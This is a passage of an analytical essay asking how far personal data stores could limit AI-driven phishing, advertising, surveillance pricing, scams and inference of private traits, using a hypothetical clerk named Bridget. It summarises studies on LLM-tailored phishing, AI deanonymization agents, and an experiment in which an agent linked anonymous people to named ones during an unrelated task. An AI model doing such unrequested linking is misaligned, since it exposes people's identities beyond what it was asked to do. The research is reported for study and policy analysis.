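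Much of that gap may have little to do with personal data. Another group all received the same email, written by human experts and offering research jobs to students of any subject, and 54% of them clicked too. The experts needed to know only that the recipients studied or worked at a university. But each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the shared email and the individual ones. The volunteers had also signed up for marketing emails related to their field, which may have made every well-written message more believable.

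A much larger test took place at a German university during its regular security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, report that 10.0% of staff clicked on emails that an AI had tailored from public web pages, compared with about 4% for generic emails. This comparison overstates the benefit of tailoring. Every tailored email went to someone with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none, who were less likely to click on a generic email in the first place. About 600 people with public information also received a generic email, which allows a fairer comparison:

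| Public information about the person | Tailored by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Across the top three rows, the average click rate is 10.4% for the tailored emails, 6.8% for the AI's generic email and 4.9% for the human's. The tailored rate is therefore 1.5 to 2.1 times the generic rates, not almost three times. These ratios are rough because each generic figure in those rows comes from only about 100 people. The subjects also differed: the generic emails were about a staff survey or a password, while many of the tailored ones were about conferences and research projects.

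More data didn't help the AI. Staff with the longest public profiles clicked on tailored emails about half as often as other staff, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, it tended to paraphrase and lose the specific details. A human researcher who spent seven minutes on each person, using the same kind of public information, did far better, getting 24.2% of 99 people to click. The team used small AI models running on its own hardware, so stronger models might approach the human's rate without any private records.

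Some useful details are less likely to be public, such as whom someone is working with on a project. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for such details and had GPT-4o use them to write phishing emails. When GPT-4o had only their workplace, participants said they would click 31.9% of the time. Adding their name, job title and duties raised this to about 36%, and adding a colleague and a shared project raised it to 43.0%. Participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures show which messages looked convincing, not how many people would fall for them.

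Wrong details also backfired, as when one email mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any. In about a third of their comments on personal details, participants gave those details as a reason for suspicion.

A personal data store could protect Bridget's messages about a project, but not the facts that most of these emails used. If the bus company's website names her as its payroll clerk, a scammer already knows whom to ask about a change of bank details. Czybik and colleagues point out that many institutions can't simply remove staff names and roles from their websites. In their test, the 48% of staff whose email addresses led to no public information were the best protected from tailored emails, because the AI had no personal details to use.

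### Advertising without outside data

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it can see what people do there. Many shops also send Meta records of what people buy on the shops' websites and apps. These records reach Meta by two of the five routes, since a shop observes a purchase and then passes the record on.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what such data is worth in a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta normally showed these advertisements to people its model predicted would buy the product. For a small share of the audience, it instead chose people predicted to click on the advertisement, using activity on its own platforms. In both cases, Meta withheld the advertisement from some people at random so that the researchers could count only the purchases the advertisement caused.

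Wernerfelt and colleagues report that the median cost of gaining a customer rose by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, without the data that shops send to Meta. At those prices, a $10,000 budget would bring in about 200 customers instead of 262. So if personal data stores blocked the shops' reports but Meta kept its own data, advertisers would still gain about three-quarters as many customers for the same money.

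Even the 24% depends on many people's purchases disappearing from the reports at once. The reports in this experiment were mainly used to train Meta's model on what buyers have in common. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* explains that when someone buys a pair of shoes, the algorithm can show the same shoes to people it classifies as similar. Even if Bridget kept her purchases in a personal data store, a minority of shoppers willing to share theirs might be enough to train the model, as with the supermarket's guess about diabetes.

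A pod cannot stop a shop from reporting its own record of a sale, although Apple's tracking prompt lets iPhone users refuse some of this sharing.

The experiment changed only a small part of the advertising on one company's platforms. If all outside data vanished, the price of advertising space might fall, and Meta would have more reason to improve the models that use its own data. Either change would reduce the long-term loss. One of the four authors works for Meta, which benefits from evidence that the data is valuable, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

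It is harder to show that the lost influence was harmful. An earlier presentation of the work, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), followed buyers for six months. Advertisers paid 16% more to gain each long-term customer when they didn't have the outside data. People who keep buying from a shop probably don't feel that it tricked them the first time. This counts against the supporters' fifth premise, that much of the influence a data store removes is manipulative, because some of that influence shows people things they are glad to buy.

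A store could also hide data that matters little to websites that sell advertising space. According to *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, these websites get most of the value of tracking from an identifier that lets them recognise a user, and the user's browsing history adds only a little. If Bridget's store kept her history private but websites could still recognise her, they would lose very little money.

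### Prices for one person

Some businesses use personal data to set the price each customer sees, which critics call surveillance pricing. Two people can see different prices for the same thing at the same moment, unlike with a rush-hour fare increase, which applies to everybody. The data can come from the seller's own observations, data brokers and an algorithm's estimates of how much someone would pay.

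The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has confirmed that tools for setting prices using personal data exist. In January 2025 its staff reported on documents from companies that help retailers set prices, including Mastercard and Accenture. Retailers can track behaviour, from mouse movements to products left in an online basket, and use it to adjust prices. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said that retailers "frequently" did this. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* describes the published summaries as heavily redacted. These first findings don't establish how many customers paid more or by how much.

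Public evidence about the prices people actually see is limited, although people think grocery shops, airlines and ride companies use surveillance pricing widely (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Most of the cases below come from that article and from *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026). The last comes from a policy the FTC proposed in August 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises in *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*.

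| Claim | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Booking sites charged people in San Francisco more for the same New York hotel rooms | Location | Reporters changed their browser's location and compared prices |
| A television cost $100 more once the customer reached the store's car park | Location | An investigation recorded both prices |
| Target's prices differed between the car park and the shop | Location | Prosecutors sued, and Target settled for $5 million in 2022 |
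| A grocery delivery platform's prices for different people varied by up to 23% | Unclear | An investigation recorded the gaps, but random price tests could also produce them |
| A ride company charged more when a phone's battery was low | Phone battery | A whistleblower's allegation |
| Kroger, a supermarket chain, sets prices from personal data | Shopper profiles | Campaigners' suspicion, which Kroger denies |
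| A ride company charges more in a life-threatening emergency | Health | A hypothetical example from the FTC |

The better-documented cases rely on location, which people can often hide with a setting on their phone or browser, so a data store would add little protection. The more disturbing claims, about batteries and emergencies, remain allegations or hypotheticals. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. Their answers may provide better evidence.

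Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have passed bans on pricing based on personal data. New York City's council approved one in November 2026, and it was awaiting the mayor's signature mid-month. The city's bill would forbid most such pricing even if the business told customers about it. The FTC's proposal relies on disclosure instead. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes the agency as explaining that Congress has not given it authority to prohibit the practice "in all circumstances".

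New York's bill would also let customers ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price. The access trail in a data store can't show that. But the bill exempts insurance, so it would not stop an insurer from using Bridget's glucose readings to set her premium. It also permits loyalty discounts based on past purchases, if the business doesn't combine the purchase data with other personal data.

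Hiding data can also deprive people of discounts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the FTC that many retailers personalise prices to charge some people less. Suppose a shop charges strangers £10 for an item, but charges £12 to customers who seem willing to pay more and £9 to customers who seem likely to leave. If personal data stores hid everyone's data from the shop, everyone would pay £10. Customers who had been paying £12 would save £2, and those who had been paying £9 would pay £1 more. Bridget might well be one of the customers paying more in a week when she was short of money.

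The shop could also offer the £9 price to anyone who shared their data. If everyone who expected to qualify shared it, those who refused would mostly be people willing to pay £12. The shop could then charge them £12 without knowing anything else about them. A ban on personalised prices would prevent this, but a right to refuse access would not.

### Moments of weakness

Critics of profiling often warn that AI systems will approach people when they are grieving, in debt or struggling with an addiction. This would increase a system's influence only if the system could detect such moments, someone used that knowledge to time the approach, and the approach worked better then than at other times. Detection is the most plausible of the three, since companies already build models that estimate loneliness and money trouble.

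Some of the clearest evidence that people exploit such weaknesses comes from organised crime. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams, many of them victims of trafficking. The scammers pose as a friend or partner for weeks before pushing a fake investment. They look for people who are lonely, trusting and well off, and drop anyone who keeps asking questions or has little money, so someone deep in debt would be a poor target for this kind of scam.

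The scammers learn most of this by asking. One worker described having to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. Personal data stores offer almost no protection against scammers who get information this way.

AI systems can do the same work. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one of whom was secretly an AI. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI, compared with about four (18%) for the human. The size of the gap is uncertain because the numbers are small and the partners recommended different apps. The AI used its persona, its instructions and what participants had told it, and some participants praised it as a good listener.

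Evidence about ordinary companies is weaker. The allegation that the ride company used phone batteries to set prices rests on a whistleblower's account. If it is true, the company charged people more when they had few alternatives. The FTC offers its other examples, such as a delivery firm that raises prices for people who can't leave home, only for discussion. None of these sources documents a company targeting grief, debt or addiction.

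The value of good timing is also unknown. Suppose that a fraction *q* of Bridget's evenings are bad ones, and that she is *k* times as likely to buy insurance on a bad evening as on any other. An insurer that picks a bad evening for its advertisement sells at *k* times the ordinary rate, while one that picks an evening at random sells at 1 + *q*(*k* − 1) times that rate. Hiding which evenings are bad therefore removes this share of its sales:

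(1 − *q*)(*k* − 1) / *k*

If one evening in four is bad and she is twice as likely to buy on those evenings, the insurer loses 37.5% of its sales when it can't tell which evenings are bad. If she is only 20% more likely to buy, it loses 12.5%, and if fear makes her put off the decision, it sells more without knowing. None of the experiments on phishing, advertising or romance scams measured *k*, so any figure for the harm done by timing is a guess. The insurer might also recognise bad evenings from her use of its app, even if her store hid the readings.

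### How much a store could remove

These estimates treat the data as if it had vanished, which is the best a store could achieve:

| Influence | Main source of the data | Share of the effect that depends on it | Could a store withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing tailored from web pages | Public | 35% to 53% of clicks | Hardly at all |
| Phishing that names a colleague and a project | Public or private | About 16% of stated clicks | If the details appear nowhere else |
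| Advertisements based on purchases elsewhere | Observed by shops and passed on | About 24% of extra customers | If most shoppers refuse and shops comply |
| Personal prices | Observed, bought and inferred | Unknown | In part, but refusing may cost money |
| Romance scams | Told to the scammer | Unknown | No |
| Timing an approach to a bad moment | Observed and inferred | Unknown | In part |

Personal data contributes several times as large a share to phishing and advertising as the 5% or so it contributed to political persuasion, so the fourth premise is better supported here. But the data used for phishing, which has the largest share, is already public. Stores would weaken advertising most. They might remove up to about a quarter of the extra sales it produces on a platform like Meta, but much less if a minority of shoppers kept sharing their purchases. That would make legal and often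 welcome advertisements more expensive without affecting most fraud.

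## What AI can infer from public traces and other people's data

A data store achieves much less if an AI system can work out the facts it hides from Bridget's posts or her friends' data. The supporters' third premise, that systems with less detailed profiles predict people less accurately, depends on how often such guesses are right.

### From likes to language models

In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used people's Facebook "likes" to predict private traits such as sexual orientation. Their predictions, like Target's predictions of pregnancy, depended on volunteers who had disclosed the trait. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 review, lists seven studies that predicted sexual orientation. Two used likes, and others used data such as friendship networks, location check-ins and photographs from a dating site.

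Large language models can infer personal details without such volunteers, because they have already learned from vast amounts of text how people in different places and jobs tend to write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. In one illustration, GPT-4 infers that a commuter who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn that way. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. Models could still infer attributes after software had stripped out personal details, because slang and passing remarks still revealed them.

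The 85% is measured against labels that Staab and colleagues made by reading the profiles themselves, because they had no independent record of who these people were. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and they found enough evidence for 1,184 of them, or 28%. They could label income for only 53 people. The model therefore found most of what a careful human reader could find, at about a hundredth of the cost, but that is far less than 85% of the facts about a typical user.

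Later work has checked AI inferences against more reliable data. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in a label beside their username, and removed comments that gave the answers directly. When GPT-4o received a person's whole history at once, it was right 92.1% of the time, counting an age range as right if it contained the true age, but seven users' histories were too long for it to process. The paper's own system first sorts each history into a map of linked facts. It was right less often, 80.8% of the time for age and 88.5% for sex, but it handled every history and showed which comments it had relied on.

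Those comments typically made up about 3% of a person's history, or about 13 comments for someone with this group's average of 450. GPT-4o still inferred the right answer 51.9% of the time when given only the cited comments, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments. A person could use such a tool to find and delete their most revealing posts, though other people may already have copied them.

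Broad facts are easier to infer than specific ones. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), models estimated people's occupations from 50 tweets per person, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the categories were more specific. A system might infer that Bridget works in an office but not that she runs the payroll.

Photographs can reveal where people have been. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a photo. Climate and terrain mostly helped it find the right region, while small local details helped it find the street. Shi and colleagues also built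 software that changes those details before someone posts a photo. This cut the share placed within a kilometre to 3.8%, but the person has to be willing to post a slightly false picture of the place.

### Who the models get wrong

Many of these guesses depend on stereotypes, so they are less accurate for people who don't fit those stereotypes. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own demographics, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

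The model's F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of what the model could learn about their country and gender. Yet it classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men. It got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often taking fluent English as a sign that someone was American or British. It didn't correctly identify the age group of anyone aged 45 or over.

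A model with these habits might infer that Bridget is a young man if she often asked her assistant about spreadsheets. The mistake would give her some privacy, but an advertiser or employer could still act on it.

What AI can infer also depends on the kind of data. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT conversations, Google searches and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian participants. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference. Someone who locked away only one of these records would therefore hide some facts much better than others.

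### Putting a name to an account

Suppose Bridget also writes about her diabetes on a patients' forum under a false name. Her employer could read every post without learning anything about her, unless someone connected the account to her real name.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can make such connections. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised what each person had revealed and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for someone who fitted the summary, and either named a person or declined to guess. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

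Lermen and colleagues warn that these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and may mention their employers and cities freely. With more careful users, the agent would find fewer people, and a smaller share of the names it gave would be right. It named the wrong person in 25 of the 338 cases, or about 7%. If it made mistakes at the same rate but correctly identified only 10% of people, just 57% of its names would be right, and Bridget's employer could easily accuse the wrong payroll clerk.

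People who share little are also much harder to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions in two and treated each half as a separate account. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, their system matched the two halves for 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both, but for only 3.1% of those with one film in common.

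Very small amounts of data can be enough to identify someone when the set of possible people is limited. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a rough record of a few films that someone had rated on Netflix, then asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous histories. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older method that specialists had designed for the task. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

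Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web search 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent correctly named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so a typical history would probably be harder to trace. Naming the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness or debt.

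An agent may make these connections even when nobody asks it to. In a set of artificial cases, Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 an ordinary analysis task involving two sets of records, and it linked the anonymous person to a named one in 16 of 20 cases. An instruction to respect privacy reduced this linking but also made the agents worse at their task.

### People who aren't on the network

Other people's data can expose someone who shares nothing. When members of a social network upload their address books, the network receives information about people who never joined. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used members' friendships and email contacts to predict which non-members knew each other.

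In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) studied the growth of Friendster, a defunct social network. Using only data from people who had already joined, he predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other.

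*Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) later tested a very simple method, which guessed that a person lived in the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter before them. Half of the guesses were within 69 kilometres of the right place, while guesses based on random users were typically more than 6,000 kilometres away. The method named the right city 32% of the time. Location is unusually well suited to this method because friends often live near one another.

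Garcia could check the answers in these two tests because everyone in them eventually joined the network. People who never join may have fewer friends on it or less typical ones. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia also notes that his results show only that companies could build such profiles, not that they do.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how well an ideal system could predict the next word a Twitter user would write. With posts from both the user and their contacts, such a system could be right at most about 64% of the time. With only the contacts' posts, the limit was about 61%, or 95% of the accuracy achievable with both. Posts from eight or nine contacts were as informative as the user's own past posts.

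However, ordinary English and the day's news make many words predictable no matter who is writing. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts' posts with posts by strangers, the limit was still 51.2%. Real contacts added 9.6 percentage points, and the user's own posts added another 3.2. On this measure, contacts supply about three-quarters of the information that strangers can't, rather than 95%.

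A system can also predict a person's words without learning much about the person. It could expect Bridget to write "late" after "the bus was" and still know nothing about her health. The Twitter study of location is better evidence of what friends reveal, because it compared guesses with each person's actual location.

### Feelings and personality

Private messages might show how someone feels even if their public posts don't. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) obtained 2.41 million Instagram messages from the accounts of 80 adolescents in a study of depression and suicide risk. Ten AI models used each adolescent's messages from the past month to estimate their answers to eight questionnaires about that month.

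The models did best on things that happen in messages. Their estimates of how often the adolescents discussed mental health online correlated at 0.38 with the adolescents' own answers, and their estimates of online discrimination correlated at 0.31. For social support, the correlation was −0.22, so the models tended to give higher scores to adolescents who reported less support. The negative sign could be chance in a group this small, but the models failed to identify who felt supported. They often treated a kind message as proof that its recipient felt better.

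These were open models that could run inside a secure system, and a stronger model might interpret the messages better. But many of the missing facts may never have been in the messages. For example, an adolescent can thank everyone for ten sympathetic replies without mentioning that they still feel alone.

Personality estimates have similar limits. Psychologists usually measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious or upset). *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Peters and Matz in which GPT models estimated these traits from Facebook posts. These estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at 0.29 to 0.33. The 2026 study instead had an AI ask 33 people about their lives in 20 short conversations, and reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.58.

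One way to interpret a correlation *r* is to ask how often the estimate would put someone on the correct side of average. If both the estimates and the true scores follow a normal distribution, the answer is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

| What the AI estimated | Evidence | Correlation | Correct side of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Facebook posts | 0.29 to 0.33 | 59% to 61% |
| Personality | 20 guided conversations | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |
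| How often someone discussed mental health online | A month of private messages | 0.38 | 62% |
| Social support | A month of private messages | −0.22 | 43% |

An advertiser who used Facebook posts to find anxious people would be right only a little more often than a coin toss, although a small advantage can still be profitable across millions of people.

A person's posts may sometimes add nothing to an AI's ability to infer their personality. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and three open models to complete a personality questionnaire as a particular Facebook user would. Giving the models the user's posts did not consistently improve their answers, and giving them more posts did not reliably help. The models often gave answers near the middle of the scale, so they did worse on people with very high or very low scores, such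 as someone unusually anxious, whom a manipulator would most want to find.

### Does a fuller record make a better copy?

A "digital twin" is an AI model that uses one person's records to predict how that person would answer new questions. Researchers can use digital twins to test the third premise directly, by giving the model a detailed or sparse profile and measuring how much difference the detail makes.

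In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, thinking and finances. In 19 new studies, they compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a news article or apply for a job.

They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, if the person answered 5 and the twin answered 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

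| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of only the 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, and the tiny difference could be chance. The correlation was about a third higher with the full record, but still weak.

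Accuracy and correlation can differ because a model can be accurate without telling people apart. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on the scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 4 for everyone scores 0.93 for accuracy, but its predictions don't show who gave the highest answer. That is enough for a shop that wants to know how popular a product will be. A company deciding whom to target needs to know how people differ, so correlation is the better guide to what it gains from a full profile.

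*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports better results for twins built from a long-running German survey, whose mixed records resemble what companies collect about customers. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.590, which is enough to put someone on the correct side of average about 70% of the time. Both measures rose as the models received more data, with smaller gains towards the end. The correlation was probably higher partly because the test questions came from the same survey as the records, so a twin may already have seen the person's answers to similar questions, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were tested on entirely new studies.

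Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe twins that Park and colleagues made from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Here too, the richer record improved accuracy, with these twins scoring 0.83 on a general survey, compared with 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again two weeks later.

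The relevance of the data may matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins predicted personality nearly as well from a selection of records closely related to personality as from the full set. If the same is true of other traits, Bridget could refuse access to most of her store and still reveal a trait by opening one relevant folder. In a separate decision-making test, Zhang and Ma's twins were 68% to 72% accurate, but most of their correlations on single questions were below 0.30.

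### Which facts a store could protect

The third premise is false for some kinds of fact and true for others. For Bridget, the evidence suggests roughly this division:

| Kind of fact | Bridget's case | Where an AI system could find it | Could a store hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics and location | Her sex, rough age and town | Her posts and photos, and her friends | Hardly at all |
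| The owner of a pseudonymous account | Her posts on the patients' forum | Details she mentions there and elsewhere | No, but posting less would help |
| A lasting condition | Her diabetes | Public hints, or private records | In part |
| Exact or changing facts | Her glucose readings; the weeks when money is short | Mostly her own records | Yes, if nobody else holds them |
| Feelings and personality | How frightened or supported she feels | No reliable source, though a chatbot can ask | There is little in the records to hide |

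Basic facts about people are hard to hide because they affect so much of what people write and whom they know. Even if someone stopped posting, their friends' locations would suggest where they lived.

Her diabetes is harder to infer. Her post about the charity walk suggests some connection with the disease, but people also walk for a parent or a friend. None of these experiments measured how well a model can diagnose someone from such hints. If a store hid her medical records and purchases, an observer could only suspect that she has diabetes. That protection would disappear if someone identified her forum account, where she has written openly about the disease.

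A personal data store is most useful for exact, changing facts, such as last night's glucose reading. Many of the experiments used older models. Newer, more capable ones will probably find more clues in public posts, but they can't recover a number that nobody has published. A bank would still know when a customer was short of money, whatever the customer kept in their store.

Feelings are hard to infer even with access to private records. If Bridget let the insurer read her glucose data, it would know which evenings her readings were high but would have to guess which ones had frightened her. This makes manipulation based on her emotions less precise than critics of profiling often fear. But the insurer may not need to understand her feelings. It could send advertisements after different readings, see what led customers to buy, and repeat it. It would need the readings to do this, and Bridget's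 data store could withhold hers.

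## How many people use personal data stores

Personal data stores can't limit AI systems' power over people if few people use them or if companies never request data from them. Businesses have tried to popularize them since the late 1990s, mostly without success. South Korea and India have persuaded tens of millions of people to direct where their financial data goes, but the companies that held the data still keep it.

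### From infomediaries to pods

The first companies in this business called themselves infomediaries. An infomediary would hold consumers' data and negotiate with businesses over who could use it and on what terms. Narayanan and colleagues trace much of the excitement to a 1999 book, *Net Worth*, which raised hopes that private contracts could make privacy law unnecessary.

Lumeria's customers entered their own details. AllAdvantage recorded what its members did online and paid them for it out of advertising revenue. More than ten million people joined AllAdvantage after its launch in 1999, but it lost a lot of money and closed in early 2001. Lumeria and several similar companies failed around the same time.

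AllAdvantage's membership shows that more accounts can mean less privacy. Its members agreed to closer observation in return for money, so each new account gave advertisers more information about someone.

Others soon revived the idea under new names. Mydex was founded in Britain in 2007, and Narayanan and colleagues write that its white paper repeated much of what Lumeria had written ten years earlier. Much of Mydex's work since then has been with public services in Scotland. Digi.me began around 2009 as a program for backing up social media accounts, and merged with an American data store called Personal in 2017. The Hub of All Things grew out of a British university project that started in 2013. CitizenMe, a London company from the same period, pays people small sums to answer questions and share data. No independent count shows that any of the four reached a mass audience.

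Berners-Lee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Solid in the mid-2010s. Inrupt launched in 2018 to sell it, and its most ambitious customer was a government. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, took over running the Solid project in 2024. Nobody can say exactly how many Solid pods exist, because anyone can host one without registering it.

### The Flemish experiment

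In December 2021, a note to the government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, proposed spending €7 million to start SolidLab, a research programme on personal data stores (Vlaamse Regering, 2021). The region's public administration, the Vlaamse overheid, promised secure data storage to every citizen who wanted it. Flanders has about 6.9 million residents, according to Statistics Flanders.

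A new public company, Athumi, was to build the system. It would supply the technology without dealing with citizens directly, according to Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*. People would get their pods through itsme, an app that many Belgians already used to prove their identity.

Athumi's first annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), doesn't include the number of people with a pod. It lists 5,332 companies and 913,000 transactions, but these totals cover all of Athumi's platforms, most of which have nothing to do with pods. One platform handled 283,229 requests that year from people who were about to dig and needed to know where the underground cables and pipes were. Computable reported that Athumi, at its launch in May 2023, hoped to sign up about 5,000 companies and handle a million transactions by the end of the year.

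The pod platform had one service in regular use, which let job applicants send a certified copy of their diploma to the recruitment company Randstad. This saves applicants some trouble, but most people need it only a few times in their lives. It also doesn't hide anything from an AI system, because it exists to give Randstad a document. itsme and Athumi later presented a second service, for students who need to prove that they are enrolled. Athumi also completed a trial with health data and supplied test versions of its system to the Flemish public broadcaster, a research institute and a group of Dutch media organisations.

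The government put another €9.5 million of capital into Athumi in 2024, according to *Beleids- en begrotingstoelichting Digitalisering en Facilitair Management* by Diependaele, the minister responsible. He also describes a successful pilot for the Dutch media and a link between the pods and Mijn Burgerprofiel, the government's website and app for public services. The link would let residents see what was in their pod and control who had access. In March 2024, Inrupt (2024) announced that it had renewed its partnership with Athumi to meet demand from businesses.

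In October 2026 the newspaper De Tijd reported that Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros in starting capital, and that its losses were growing. Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) summarises the article. This seems to contradict Athumi's report of a working service in 2023. Probably the diploma service worked but the general-purpose vault, where residents could keep any data they liked, was never delivered.

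Despite the failure, Flemish people do use digital services. They logged in to Mijn Burgerprofiel 32.5 million times in 2024, and its app passed a million downloads in 2025. Digitaal Vlaanderen's *Jaarrapport 2025* partly credits a new feature for service vouchers, which people use to pay for subsidised help at home. People had a reason to open the app that a pod containing one diploma couldn't give them.

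Athumi itself did better where its customers had little choice. Since January 2024, every request for official information about a property being sold in Flanders has gone through its property platform, and Athumi charges a fee each time. Employers and shops had no similar duty to use pods.

### South Korea's MyData

Since January 2022, South Korea has required banks, insurers and card companies to send a customer's records to a licensed "MyData" operator if the customer asks. The operator, which may be a bank or a technology company such as Kakao Pay, displays all the records in one app.

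Song's *MyData, 18.4 Million Cumulative Sign-ups in Just Two Months* reported 18.4 million sign-ups within about two months. The total grew to 110 million by the end of 2023. By July 2026, the service had 189.99 million users, according to Financial News' *"We Will Ease Regulations on AI Adoption"... FSC Releases MyData Development Plan* (2026). South Korea has about 52 million residents, so this figure, about 3.7 sign-ups per resident, must count people once for every operator they join.

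Many of these accounts may be idle. Asia Economy's *One Year Since Launch, Successful Growth* cites a survey from the first year in which only about three in ten subscribers were active users. Data transfers totaled 1.6252 trillion by July 2026, or about 19 a day for every resident since the scheme began. Apps must be making most of these transfers automatically, so the total doesn't show how many subscribers are active now.

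Figures from a single operator contain fewer duplicates. Asia Economy's *Kakao Pay Surpasses 20 Million Domestic MyData Subscribers for the First Time* reports that Kakao Pay's subscribers in April 2025 equaled about three-fifths of the number of South Koreans aged 19 to 64. Even if only three in ten of them were active, six million people would be using its service, far more than any personal data store is known to have reached.

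The apps do things that people value. Since February 2026, customers have been able to authorise an operator once to keep asking their bank for a lower interest rate. Financial News (2026) reported that banks received 2.679 million such requests in the first half of the year, up 77% from the previous six months.

But MyData doesn't reduce what companies know about people. The original bank keeps its records, and the operator gets a copy of them, along with copies of the records other companies hold about the same person. If Bridget lived in Seoul and used Kakao Pay, one company could see her salary, her insurance and all her card payments together. It could use them to recommend a loan in a week when she was short of money. She would have decided who received the data, but her decision would have given that company a more complete profile of her than any of her banks had before.

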